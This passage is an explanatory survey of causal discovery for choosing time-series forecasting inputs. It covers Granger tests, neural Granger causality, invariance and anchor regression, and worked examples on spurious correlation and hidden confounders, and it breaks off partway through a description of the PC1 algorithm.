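# Causal discovery for choosing forecasting inputs: does it make time-series models more robust?

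## Why forecasters rely on unstable inputs, and why direct causes might help

Time-series forecasting uses past records to predict a quantity's future values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand or a storm's wind speed a day ahead. The series a model predicts is the *target*. The model may use the history of the target and of other series, and each past value of each series counts as one *input*. The number of inputs grows quickly because every series can enter at many time lags. For forecasts of tropical cyclones, *Selecting Robust Features for Machine Learning Applications Using Multidata Causal Discovery* (Ganesh, Beucler and colleagues, 2023) began with 234 weather series at 17 lags each, or 3,978 candidate inputs.

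A forecasting model learns from one period and then has to work in another. Some researchers address this problem with causal discovery, which estimates cause-and-effect relations from data, in this field mostly observational rather than experimental data. They estimate which inputs directly influence the target and keep only those, in the hope that the model will remain accurate when conditions change. Others leave the inputs as they are and try to model the hidden conditions that disturb the relation between inputs and target.

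A *distribution shift* is any difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a summer may be hotter than any on record, but people still use their air conditioners the same way at a given temperature. A *concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, so that the same temperature now goes with a different electricity demand. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) makes the same distinction for forecasting models, between shifts in the history a model receives and shifts in what follows a given history.

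Recent models still have this problem. Developers train *time series foundation models* on many series and then apply them to new ones, and some newer models also accept related series as inputs. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) observes that it remains unclear when and how forecasters should use these related series. *CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on 88,476 series and found that the error almost always rose when inputs that encode actions moved outside their historical range. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) examined two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, on series whose input and target share a common cause. When the input changed, both models adjusted their forecasts according to the long-run association between the two series, which is wrong if somebody changed the input from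 outside.

### An input that predicts without influencing

Google Flu Trends, launched in November 2008, used Google searches to estimate the spread of influenza in the United States. It estimated the weekly share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The estimates were for the current week rather than a later one, but that difference doesn't matter here. To choose the inputs, the developers took weekly counts for 50 million common queries and ranked the queries by how closely each had followed the official figures. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* reports that the 45 highest-scoring queries gave the best fit, and that all of them appeared to be about such illnesses, but that the top 100 also included "high school basketball".

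Basketball searches and influenza cases are correlated because both rise in winter, but neither causes the other. This is a *spurious correlation*, a statistical link between an input and the target that does not come from the input influencing the target. A model that uses basketball searches to forecast influenza could do well for years, as long as influenza kept peaking in winter.

Google Flu Trends stopped tracking official flu figures closely in spring 2009, when a new strain reached the United States and spread through the summer. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) found that the correlation between the model's estimates and the official figures was 0.906 from September 2003 to March 2009, but only 0.290 from the end of March to the start of August 2009. Searches about basketball did not cause the drop, because the developers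 had excluded them from the model. Searches about complications of influenza, such as pneumonia, had made up 42% of the model's search volume, and people now made fewer of them than expected from the official figures. Cook and colleagues also suggest other explanations, including that people may search differently in summer, but they could not determine which mattered most.

Illness causes searches about pneumonia but not searches about basketball, so for pneumonia the influence runs from the target to the input. Even so, the relation between pneumonia searches and illness did not stay stable. Yet estimates from the single query "symptoms of flu", which is also an effect of illness, kept following the official figures closely through the pandemic. When an input does not influence the target, the link between them can break, but we can't tell from the causal structure whether or when it will.

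### Causal graphs and the smallest sufficient set

A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. For time series, each variable appears once for every point in time, so the arrows have time lags. For example, an arrow may run from yesterday's temperature to today's demand. A *direct cause* of the target, also called a parent, is a variable with an arrow to the target. A *confounder* influences both an input and the target, as winter does in the basketball case, and it is hidden if nobody has measured it.

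The graph also shows which variables are useful for prediction. Once a model includes the season, basketball searches add nothing to its estimate of influenza. The smallest set of variables that makes all the others redundant in this way is the target's *Markov blanket*. Under some conditions this set is unique and, as *Model-Augmented Estimation of Conditional Mutual Information for Feature Selection* (2019) explains, consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

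The last group can help even when it is unrelated to the variable being forecast. Suppose that electricity demand and the price of gas are unrelated, but both influence the price of electricity. A high electricity price is then evidence of high demand, but weaker evidence if gas was also expensive. Knowing the gas price therefore helps in inferring demand from the electricity price.

Most of the Markov blanket is unavailable in forecasting. If effects take time, the direct effects of tomorrow's demand occur after tomorrow, so a forecaster cannot observe them in time. Without those effects, their other causes no longer help either. For time series, *Causal Feature Selection for Weather-Driven Residential Load Forecasting* (Zhang, Mirallès and colleagues, 2025) therefore narrows the blanket to the direct causes available at the time of the forecast.

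Runge, Donner and Kurths (2015), in *Optimal model-free prediction from multivariate time series*, give the proof. They write the next value of the target as

$$Y_{t+1} = f(\mathcal{P}, \eta),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of direct causes, which may include past values of the target, and $\eta$ is random noise. Let $\mathbf{X}^-$ stand for the entire past of all the series. The *mutual information* $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowledge of $B$ reduces the uncertainty about $A$, and $I(A;B \mid C)$ measures the same for somebody who already knows $C$. The information that the past holds about the next value splits into two parts:

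$$I(Y_{t+1}; \mathbf{X}^-) = I(Y_{t+1}; \mathcal{P}) + I(Y_{t+1}; \mathbf{X}^- \setminus \mathcal{P} \mid \mathcal{P}).$$

The second part is the predictive information that the rest of the past adds once the direct causes are known. It is zero if the noise driving the target is independent of the noise driving the other series. The direct causes then carry all the predictive information in the past, and dropping any one of them loses some. A hidden confounder violates this independence condition.

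This form of the result applies to forecasts one step ahead. In a forecast two steps ahead, some direct causes of the target have not happened yet. For example, if $Y_{t+2}$ depends on $X_t$ and $Y_{t+1}$, a forecaster at time $t$ does not know $Y_{t+1}$ and has to estimate it from the variables that influence it, $Y_t$ and $X_{t-1}$. Runge and colleagues find these substitute inputs with the same algorithm. The inputs that a "causal" method keeps for longer horizons are therefore often indirect causes of the target.

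### Where causal and predictive selection part ways

The proof also implies that if the data are unlimited and nothing relevant is hidden, a forecaster who looks only for the smallest set of past inputs that gives the best one-step forecast will end up with the direct causes. Ganesh and colleagues make the same observation about their own method, noting that when only earlier values can serve as inputs, causal discovery effectively reduces to removing inputs that add no new information about the target. If a causal selection and a good predictive selection differ in practice, the difference must come from hidden variables, imperfect measurement or limited data.

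*TCD-Arena* (2026), a test bed for causal discovery methods, notes that measuring all relevant variables in a complex system is rarely feasible. This means that *causal sufficiency*, the condition that every common cause of two variables in the system is also measured, usually cannot be guaranteed. Without it, an input can improve the forecast merely by standing in for an unmeasured variable, and a test of predictive usefulness, such as the Granger test, cannot distinguish that input from a cause. *Causal Identification in Time Series Models* (2025) points out that hidden confounding can arise even when every relevant variable is recorded if the time steps are too far apart, because daily data, for example, cannot show which of two changes an hour apart came first.

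When a direct cause is measured imperfectly, inputs that are not causes can also improve a forecast. For example, if a thermometer is inaccurate, adding a second one improves the forecast of electricity demand, even though the second thermometer's readings don't affect any other variable. A purely predictive method would keep both thermometers, which is the right choice as long as both work.

The effects of limited data are the best understood. Runge and colleagues built an artificial target from seven direct causes by adding the sum of four weak ones to the product of three strong ones. They also included two decoys, each of which depended on two of the weak causes. Each factor of a product gives little information about the target on its own, and in some settings each decoy was more informative than any single cause. Ranking inputs by their individual mutual information with the target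 therefore put the decoys first, as did a stepwise search that added the most informative input at each step. By the time the stepwise search had selected all three factors of the product, it had five inputs, including both decoys, which made the forecasts worse. A search through all subsets of the estimated causes found the three factors directly.

The same experiment is evidence against keeping every cause. With 500 observations for learning, the estimated information peaked at three inputs, although all seven were real causes. Weak causes add more fitting error than information, so Runge and colleagues make a second selection from the list of causes.

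Limited data also leave a model unsure which of two similar inputs matters. Vankadara, Faller and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Forecasting*, take a series in which each value nearly equals the one before. The data fit a model in which $x_{t-1}$ drives $x_t$ about as well as one in which $x_{t-2}$ does. The two models give similar forecasts until something moves $x_{t-1}$ and $x_{t-2}$ apart, and then they disagree badly. For models that forecast with a weighted sum of past values, with no hidden common causes and no influences within a single time step, the authors bound the damage:

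$$|G - S| \le (2\kappa - 1)(S - \sigma^2).$$

Here $S$ is the model's expected squared error on ordinary data, and $\sigma^2$ is the part of that error no model can avoid. $G$ is the expected error after an outside intervention has reset one past value to a random draw from its usual range. The number $\kappa$ grows as the past values become more alike; for two successive values with correlation 0.99, it is 199. In that case, a model whose ordinary error is 1% above $\sigma^2$ could gain extra error of up to about $4\sigma^2$ under intervention, and Vankadara and colleagues show that some processes come close to the bound. With more data, $S$ approaches $\sigma^2$ and the gap closes, which agrees with the argument from unlimited data. At realistic sample sizes, accuracy on held-out data from the same period is a poor guide to accuracy when the inputs stop moving together.

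### The invariance argument

The proof by Runge and colleagues concerns a world that stays the same. The case for causes under distribution shift rests on a different idea, which Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Call each period, place or condition within which the data follow one distribution an *environment*. Suppose that in every environment $e$ the same mechanism produces the target from its direct causes:

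$$Y^e = f(X^e_{\text{direct causes}}, \varepsilon^e),$$

with noise $\varepsilon^e$ that is independent of the causes and has the same distribution everywhere. The distribution of the target, given the values of its direct causes, is then the same in every environment. Bühlmann calls the proof trivial, and it is: that distribution depends only on $f$ and on the noise, and neither varies with $e$. The causes themselves may change in frequency and size as much as they like. This property is *invariance*. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, state it for data in time order without any division into environments: the weights of the causes and the size of the noise stay fixed throughout, while the inputs may change in any way at any moment.

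Other inputs lack this assurance. The relationship between basketball searches and influenza depends on the weather, the school calendar and people's search habits, so it changes when any of them does.

Invariance leads to a result about worst cases. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give it for linear models:

$$b_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_b \; \max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_F\left[(Y - X^\top b)^2\right].$$

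The vector $b$ contains the model's weights on the inputs $X$. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of all distributions that interventions of any strength on the inputs can produce, and $\mathbb{E}_F$ is the average under one of them. The solution to the formula is the set of weights whose largest error under any of these interventions is smallest. These weights are the causal coefficients, which are zero for every input that is not a direct cause.

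A short calculation shows why. Let an intervention set the inputs to the values $a$. The target then equals $a^\top b_{\text{causal}}$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with weights $b$ has expected squared error

$$\sigma^2 + \left(a^\top (b_{\text{causal}} - b)\right)^2.$$

The second term is zero for every $a$ when the weights are causal, but with any other weights, some values of $a$ make it arbitrarily large. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) extends this reasoning beyond linear models. If a prediction function differs from the causal one at even one point, it does worse than the causal one under the intervention that sets the inputs to that point.

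Extending this guarantee to forecasts in new conditions requires three assumptions, which *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt) states for prediction in general. The inputs must include all direct causes of the target. The mechanism by which those causes produce the target must not change. Finally, the shift in conditions must affect the target only through the inputs.

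Each assumption can fail in ordinary ways. An unmeasured cause of electricity demand, such as how many people work from home, may change from year to year. Better insulation changes how much a cold day raises demand. The 2009 influenza virus disturbed the target itself, so a model built on true causes of seasonal influenza, such as cold weather and crowded rooms, would not have been protected either.

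A forecaster also cannot verify the assumptions beforehand. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) prove a version of the worst-case result for any set of inputs whose relation to the target is invariant, causal or not. They stress that training data can show whether the relation was the same across past environments, but not whether it will be the same in the next one. They doubt that anyone can say anything useful about an unseen environment without this kind of assumption.

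### What protection costs

The causal weights minimise the largest error over interventions of unlimited strength. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that real disturbances are seldom that strong. On data that resemble the training period, ordinary regression on all inputs is at least as accurate as the causal model and can be much more accurate.

When forecasting from past inputs, however, inputs that are not direct causes add no information one step ahead if nothing is hidden and measurement is exact. The causal model then loses no accuracy on familiar data, but with unlimited data it has no advantage either, because ordinary regression arrives at the same weights. A trade-off arises when something is hidden or badly measured, which is also when the first assumption, that all direct causes are among the inputs, is doubtful. Actual cases are worth examining because the theory is most secure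 where causal selection is least needed.

A small example gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose that a model already has every measured cause, and that what it cannot explain is the effect $H$ of one hidden driver, independent of the measured causes and with variance 1. A further input $Z = \gamma H + \eta$ echoes the hidden driver, with noise $\eta$ also of variance 1. In the training period $\gamma = 1$. Regression gives $Z$ a weight of one half, and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. Now let the strength of the echo change after training. The error of the model with $Z$ becomes

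$$\left(1 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4},$$

while a model without $Z$ stays at 1. If the echo loses half its strength, the model with $Z$ is still ahead, at 0.81. If the echo disappears, the error is 1.25, and if it reverses its sign, 2.5. As the echo fades, leaving $Z$ out pays only after it has lost nearly three quarters of its strength.

So keeping only causes is like buying insurance against shifts, and its value depends on how large the shifts are. The comparison of sixteen transfer tasks provides data on this question. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) add in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that a non-causal relation may be stable across the few environments in a study, even if it would fail in another. In that case, excluding the relation brings no benefit in the environments studied.

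The *anchor regression* of Rothenhäusler and colleagues is an intermediate option between ordinary regression and a causal model. It uses a variable that marks the source of the variation, such as the period or place of each observation, and adds a penalty to ordinary regression for errors that correlate with this variable. A larger penalty protects against larger shifts of the kind the variable has already produced in the training data. Under further assumptions, the weights converge to the causal weights as the penalty grows.

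### Three policies for choosing inputs

The studies of storms, power demand, stocks and other subjects mostly compare three ways of choosing inputs. One is to run a causal discovery method and keep the direct causes it estimates. These estimates may be wrong. Ganesh and colleagues warn that their selection may contain spurious inputs because they cannot rule out hidden common causes, and Zhang and colleagues call the causes they find "putative" for a similar reason.

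Another approach is to select inputs by correlation or predictive score. A simple version ranks inputs by their correlation or mutual information with the target and drops near-duplicates. More elaborate versions test subsets of inputs in the forecasting model itself or shrink the weights of weak inputs to zero during training. All of them favor inputs that predicted well in the training period. *Causality-Inspired Models for Financial Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes the choice between this approach and the causal one as a spectrum, with prediction at one end and invariance at the other.

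The remaining policy is to include every available input and let training determine how much the model relies on each. This discards no information, but it gives the model the most opportunities to fit noise and relationships that will not last.

If a model with causally selected inputs forecasts better than one with every available input, the improvement is hard to interpret. It could come from selecting causes or from having fewer inputs, which can reduce overfitting whichever inputs are kept. A fairer test of causality compares the causal selection with a non-causal selection of about the same size.

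## Granger tests: does one series help predict another?

The most widely used test for causes among time series is itself a forecasting test. The economist Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, took up a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and defined a cause as something that improves a forecast. Let $U$ be all the information in the universe up to the present, and let $U - X$ be the same information without the history of the series $X$. Then $X$ causes $Y$ if

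$$\sigma^2(Y \mid U) < \sigma^2(Y \mid U - X),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error that the best possible forecast of $Y$ makes. The history of $X$ must therefore contain something about the future of $Y$ that no other series contains. The direction of influence comes from time alone, since Granger assumed that the future cannot cause the past.

Granger called the part of the definition that requires all the information in the universe completely unreal. To get something testable, he replaced $U$ with a list of measured series and the best possible forecast with the best linear one. Whether one series counts as causing another then depends on the list. He warned that if the list omits a series that drives both $X$ and $Y$, the test may find a causal link between them that does not exist. Researchers now use the term *Granger causality* for this reduced version, in which the past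 of one series improves the forecast of another beyond what the other available series already provide.

### The test step by step

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether temperature Granger-causes electricity demand. The forecaster first fits a regression that predicts demand from the past values of demand, temperature, and any other series on the list, then fits the same regression without temperature.

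The regression with temperature always fits the training data at least as well, because even a useless input can match some of the noise. An F-test therefore compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

$$F = \frac{(S_{\text{without}} - S_{\text{with}})/w}{S_{\text{with}}/(n - m)}.$$

$S$ is the sum of squared errors of each regression, $w$ is the number of temperature lags, $n$ is the number of observations and $m$ is the number of weights in the larger regression. For a useless input, $F$ is about 1 on average. By convention, temperature passes if a useless input would produce an $F$ at least as large in fewer than 5% of samples.

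The forecaster also has to decide how many lags to include. A common solution is the *Bayesian information criterion*, which selects the number of lags $w$ with the lowest value of

$$n \log \hat\sigma^2(w) + w \log n,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2(w)$ is the error variance with $w$ lags. The second term grows with every lag, so an extra lag has to reduce the error enough to pay for itself. The choice affects the result of the test. If demand depends on its value a week ago but the regression includes only the last three days of demand, temperature may pass merely because it carries traces of last week's demand. With too many lags, on the other hand, a real influence can get lost among weights that only fit noise.

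*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) distinguishes several versions of the test by which series the regression includes. The *pairwise* version includes only the target and one candidate. It is easy to run, but any series that moves with a real cause can pass it. Searches for basketball would probably pass a pairwise test for influenza, since both follow the season. The *conditional* or multivariate version includes the past of all the measured series, so basketball searches should fail if the season is one of them.

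The conditional version can miss useful inputs when they are near-duplicates. If the list contains two thermometers from the same street, removing either one hardly raises the error, because the other remains. Both may then fail the test, and a forecaster who keeps only inputs that pass would lose all temperature data. A *block* test avoids this by removing a whole group of series at once.

Conditional tests also need a lot of data. A single regression on all the candidate inputs in the cyclone study would have nearly 4,000 weights. Siggiridou and Kugiumtzis (2015), in *Granger Causality in Multi-variate Time Series*, note that the conditional measure may fail with many series and short records, and they restrict the regression to selected lagged values. Another approach is to penalise the size of the weights so that most become zero. Gregorová (2018), in *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection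 with Structures and Nonlinearities*, used such penalties in forecasting models that find the Granger links during fitting, including one designed to find a few leading indicators on which groups of other series depend.

Testing many candidates creates false positives even if every test works as intended. Of 200 useless inputs, about ten will pass at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, but each input then has to pass at the 0.025% level, and weak causes will often fail.

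Long records create a different problem, because $F$ grows with the number of observations. With 10,000 observations, an input that reduces the squared error by a tenth of a percent will typically pass, although the improvement is too small to matter to a forecaster. In their study of advertising and consumption, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) argued that the best evidence comes from forecasts of data that were not used to fit the model. This standard is stricter and closer to what a forecaster needs.

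### Why trending series look related

The F-test assumes that the regression's errors are independent. Many economic series violate this assumption badly if the regression does not account for their persistence. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, demonstrated the resulting false positives with *random walks*, series in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. They generated unrelated random walks of 50 values each and regressed one on another. A test at the 5% level should have found a relation in about 5 of 100 simulations, but it found one in 76. With five unrelated inputs, it found one in 96.

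This happens because a random walk stays close to its last value, so 50 observations contain far fewer than 50 independent pieces of evidence. The series may have only two or three long swings, and the swings of two unrelated series often line up by chance. Granger and Newbold calculated that the threshold for a single weight in their first experiment should have been 11.2 standard errors instead of the usual 2 or so.

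When they replaced each value with its change since the previous one, the tests found relations in 2% to 10% of simulations, which is near the intended rate. They also cite a regression of British consumption on autonomous expenditure and the money stock for 1947 to 1962, in which the two inputs explained 99% of the variation in consumption when measured in levels but none when measured in changes.

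These regressions related values at the same moment and left out the target's own past, so they were not Granger tests. A Granger test includes the target's past, which lets the regression account for most of the persistence. Granger and Newbold expected both this and the use of changes to reduce the problem but not remove it. In a second set of simulations, they added independent noise to the random walks, and tests on the changes still found relations about twice as often as they should have. Taking changes first is still sensible. Stock prices, for example, behave much like random walks, so researchers who use Granger tests to select inputs for market forecasts usually work with returns.

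### A hidden driver

Spurious regression is a statistical error that better statistics can mostly correct. A hidden common cause is more serious because even a test that works perfectly can select an input that has no influence on the target.

Suppose that rain falls on a range of hills where nobody measures it. Call the rainfall $Z$, and let its values be independent from day to day with variance 1. Two separate rivers rise in the hills. The level of the first responds after one day and the level of the second after two:

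$$X_t = Z_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad Y_t = Z_{t-2} + v_t.$$

The noise terms $u$ and $v$ are independent and each has variance 0.25. The first river has no influence on the second.

A forecaster wants to predict $Y_t$. Its own past is of no use, because each day's level reflects a different day's rain, so the squared error without $X$ is the full variance of $Y$, which is 1.25. Yesterday's level of the first river, however, is $X_{t-1} = Z_{t-2} + u_{t-1}$, and it contains exactly the rainfall that determines $Y_t$. The best weight is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $X$, or $1/1.25 = 0.8$. The forecast $0.8\,X_{t-1}$ has the squared error

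$$(1 - 0.8)^2 \cdot 1 + 0.25 + 0.8^2 \cdot 0.25 = 0.45.$$

The error falls from 1.25 to 0.45, and $X$ passes the test easily. With 100 days of data and one lag of each river, $F$ would be around 170, against a threshold of about 4. A test in the opposite direction finds no effect, since $Y$ lags behind $X$, so the result looks like one-way influence. It would also hold up on new data from the same period, so $X$ would pass the stricter standard of Ashley and colleagues too.

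Now suppose that a dam upstream begins to control the first river, and $X$ becomes noise with the same variance but no relation to the rain. The forecaster still uses the weight 0.8. The squared error becomes

$$1.25 + 0.8^2 \cdot 1.25 = 2.05,$$

which is worse than the 1.25 from ignoring $X$. The loss after the change is exactly as large as the gain before it, 0.8 in both cases. If the forecaster never updates the model, including $X$ therefore pays as long as the relation holds more than half of the time. The Granger test cannot tell the forecaster whether it will.

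Elvira gives a similar example from physiology, in which breathing influences both heart rate and blood pressure. If nobody records breathing, a Granger test may find an influence between the other two. An unmeasured intermediate step causes a different problem. If $A$ influences $B$ and $B$ influences $C$, but nobody measures $B$, then $A$ passes the test for $C$ and can be mistaken for a direct influence when it is a real but indirect one.

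Measuring the rain exactly would solve the problem of the two rivers, because the error would be 0.25 and adding $X$ would not reduce it. An imprecise rain gauge would not be enough. Granger discussed a target that follows a hidden series, with two noisy copies of that series as candidate inputs. By his own definition, both copies cause the target, although he wrote that neither does once both are on the list. With the variances used here, the error is 0.45 with one copy and 0.36 with both, so removing either raises it. A longer list of inputs therefore eliminates a stand-in only if it includes an accurate measurement of the driver itself.

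Infrequent measurement can have a similar effect. Granger observed that an influence in one direction can look like mutual influence if the interval between measurements is too long. Direct causes can also go undetected. Suppose that $A$ influences $B$ after one day and $B$ influences $C$ after another, that none of the three depends on its own past, and that the data cover only every second day. Then $A$ helps to predict $C$ but $B$ does not, because the value of $B$ that influenced $C$ fell on an unmeasured day. $A$ is therefore the right input for a forecaster who has only these data, even though $B$ is the direct cause.

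### When a Granger cause is a direct cause

*Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a series is a direct cause of the target if and only if it Granger-causes the target, given all the other measured series. The target must be a function of measured series plus noise that is independent of everything that came before. No effect may run backward in time, and the target and the inputs may not affect each other within a single time step.

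Earlier results of this kind required the researcher to observe every relevant variable. Angelis and colleagues allow hidden common causes and feedback loops among the inputs, as long as no hidden series affects both an input and the target. They also drop the common assumption of *faithfulness*, which rules out coincidences such as two influences that cancel each other exactly.

The two rivers do not meet the condition on the noise, because the error left after forecasting $Y$ from $X$ still contains part of the rainfall, which $X$ also contains. If the noise and the rainfall are normally distributed, the rivers produce the same statistics as a system in which $X$ does influence $Y$, with a weight of 0.8 and independent noise of variance 0.45. In that second system, a dam on the first river would change the second river, and the old forecast would remain accurate. No test on the original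 records can distinguish the two systems, so a researcher needs to know about the rivers themselves to tell whether $X$ influences $Y$.

The theorem concerns exact distributions. For finite data, Angelis and colleagues estimate how much the squared error drops when the candidate is added to the other inputs. For the rivers, the drop would be 0.8. They use flexible regression models instead of weighted sums, correct for those models' errors, and apply a paired t-test to the difference. The method extends the original test to nonlinear relations, but it still measures predictive value given the other measured series.

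### Neural Granger causality

A linear regression can miss an input that matters only in combination with another, or only above some threshold. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) replaces the regression with a neural network. The method trains a separate network for each target, because when one network forecasts all the series together, the inputs mix in shared layers and it is hard to tell which input affects which output.

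Each network receives the last $K$ values of every series. All the information from series $j$ has to enter through the weights that connect its values to the first layer. If these weights are all zero, the forecast cannot depend on series $j$, and the method reports no Granger link. To push unhelpful series to zero, training minimises

$$\sum_t \left(x_{t,i} - g_i(\text{past})\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \left\lVert W_j \right\rVert.$$

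The first term is the squared error of the network $g_i$ for target $i$. $W_j$ contains the first-layer weights from series $j$ at all lags, and $\lVert W_j \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. With this *group penalty*, a series stays in the model only if it reduces the forecasting error by more than its penalty. Otherwise, training sets all of its weights to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ removes more series. A variant adds penalties on distant lags, so that training also selects how far back the inputs go.

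One version of the method, cMLP, uses a simple feedforward network, and the other, cLSTM, uses a recurrent network. A recurrent network processes the series step by step and carries forward information from earlier steps, so the user does not have to set a maximum lag.

Researchers measure the accuracy of such methods on simulated systems whose links they know. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen real link ranks above a randomly chosen absent one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. On a linear system of 20 series with 1,000 time points, cMLP scored 97.0% and cLSTM 87.5%. With 500 time points, cMLP's score fell to 93.5% and cLSTM's to 63.6%.

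Recurrent versions have developed since then. *Granger Causality Using Neural Networks* (Horváth, Sultan and Ombao, 2022) applies separate penalties to series and lags, so the relevant lags can be read from a recurrent network. *Exploring Neural Granger Causality with xLSTMs* (Poonia, Divo and colleagues, 2025) uses a newer recurrent design with a more capable memory. Its method, GC-xLSTM, also learns how strongly to penalise each series, shifting the penalty from series with large weights to those with small weights until the latter drop out. GC-xLSTM shares one set of input weights across all lags, so it does not identify which lags matter.

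Poonia and colleagues compared their method with published scores on the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere. A setting called the forcing makes the system more or less chaotic. The scores are percentages, for series of 250, 500 and 1,000 time points:

| Network | Forcing 10: 250 | 500 | 1,000 | Forcing 40: 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cMLP | 86.6 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 89.6 | 95.5 |
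| cLSTM | 81.3 | 93.4 | 96.0 | 75.1 | 87.8 | 94.4 |
| GC-xLSTM | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 71.1 | 88.0 | 91.4 |

The new method has a large advantage when the data are short and the system is only mildly chaotic. In the more chaotic system, it scores below the simple feedforward network at every data length. Differences between implementations can be just as large. For the same setting, cLSTM scored 76.1% in the 2018 paper and 93.4% in the table.

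These simulations favor Granger methods because every series that matters is among the inputs. The DREAM3 data are harder. They contain five simulated gene networks, each with 100 series, hidden factors, and only 966 time points split across 46 short runs. Tank and colleagues reported that cLSTM beat earlier methods on all five networks, but scores on these data are low. Angelis and colleagues list 51% to 64% for cMLP, 52% to 63% for cLSTM, and 54% to 70% for their own method. The large number of series and the short runs may explain much of the drop, so the drop does not measure the effect of hidden factors.

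The score also leaves open how to choose $\lambda$ when selecting inputs. It summarises the ranking of links over all values of $\lambda$, but a forecaster has to pick one value and use the inputs it selects.

### Granger tests as a way to choose inputs

*Using causal discovery for feature selection in multivariate numerical time series* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2014) was among the first papers to use Granger tests to select forecasting inputs. The method first checks each series for random-walk behaviour and, where necessary, replaces it with its changes from one period to the next. It then runs pairwise tests, using the Bayesian information criterion to choose the lags, and keeps an input if it Granger-causes the target but the target does not Granger-cause it.

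The second half of this rule is questionable. If electricity prices and demand influence each other, the rule discards prices, although they are a real cause of demand and a useful input. The rule also doesn't protect against hidden drivers, because the paper assumes there are none. The first river in the example above would satisfy both halves of the rule.

The paper compares its Granger selection with other selection methods on three public data sets, using three kinds of prediction model. With linear regression, the average root mean squared error was 0.41 with all inputs and 0.33 with the Granger selection and its lags. But the other selections appear to have used only current values. Without lags, the Granger selection had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.38 for *recursive feature elimination*, a non-causal method that repeatedly drops the least useful input. Both methods kept the same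 number of inputs. The Granger selection's advantage over recursive feature elimination therefore came from the lags. One of the three data sets, on crime in American communities, is not a time series. Its rows are places, so a "lag" is the value from the preceding row in the file.

A case study on drinking water is more informative, because its models were trained on data from one year and tested on the same quarters of another. The task was to estimate the chlorine level from the water's absorption of light at 217 wavelengths. The Granger tests selected 47 wavelengths, including four of the five that experts used. If all 217 were useless, about 11 would pass by chance at the 5% level.

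Without lags, linear regression had an error of 0.46 with all 217 wavelengths and 0.30 with the 47 selected by Granger tests. The Granger selection had almost no advantage over recursive feature elimination, a non-causal method, which had an error of 0.31 with the same number of inputs. Using fewer inputs did not always reduce the error. A selection based on principal component analysis, which looks for the main patterns of variation among the inputs, kept only 17 wavelengths and had an error of 0.50. Adding lags to the Granger selection reduced its error from 0.30 to 0.21. With a support vector machine, a nonlinear model, the same selection and lags had an error of 0.26, while the experts' five wavelengths had an error of 0.23.

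## Tropical cyclones: choosing storm predictors by conditional independence

A conditional Granger test loses power with every series it includes, even when the extra series are irrelevant. Runge, Nowack and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets*, using El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects air temperatures in British Columbia about two months later. They had 468 months of records. When they added an artificial series that El Niño drives but that doesn't affect those temperatures, the test detected El Niño's influence in only 53% of simulations. When they added six more series unrelated to El Niño or the temperatures, the rate fell to 40%. Researchers can't simply leave such series out, because some might be common causes and nobody knows in advance which.

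Their solution is to find a short list of likely causes for each series, then hold only those fixed when testing a link. In the El Niño example, this kept the detection rate above 80%. Two studies of tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) use this approach to choose forecasting inputs.

### How PC1 removes inputs

The short list comes from *PC1*, a simplified version of the PC algorithm, which is named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. PC1 starts with every lagged value of every series as a possible cause of the target and removes inputs using *conditional independence tests*. These tests check whether two variables are still related when others are held fixed.

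Both cyclone studies measure the relation by *partial correlation*. To find the partial correlation between an input $X$ and the target $Y$ given a third variable $Z$, one regresses $X$ and $Y$ on $Z$ and correlates what the two regressions leave unexplained. With a single $Z$, the result is

$$\rho_{XY \mid Z} = \frac{\rho_{XY} - \rho_{XZ}\,\rho_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{XZ}^2)(1-\rho_{YZ}^2)}},$$

where $\rho_{XY}$ is the ordinary correlation between $X$ and $Y$. The algorithm then works as follows:

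1. Remove every input that has no significant correlation with the target, and rank the rest by the strength of their correlation.
2. Test each remaining input again while holding the strongest of the others fixed. Remove the inputs that are no longer significant, and update the ranking.
3. Repeat with the two strongest others, then the three strongest, and so on, until there are no further inputs to hold fixed.

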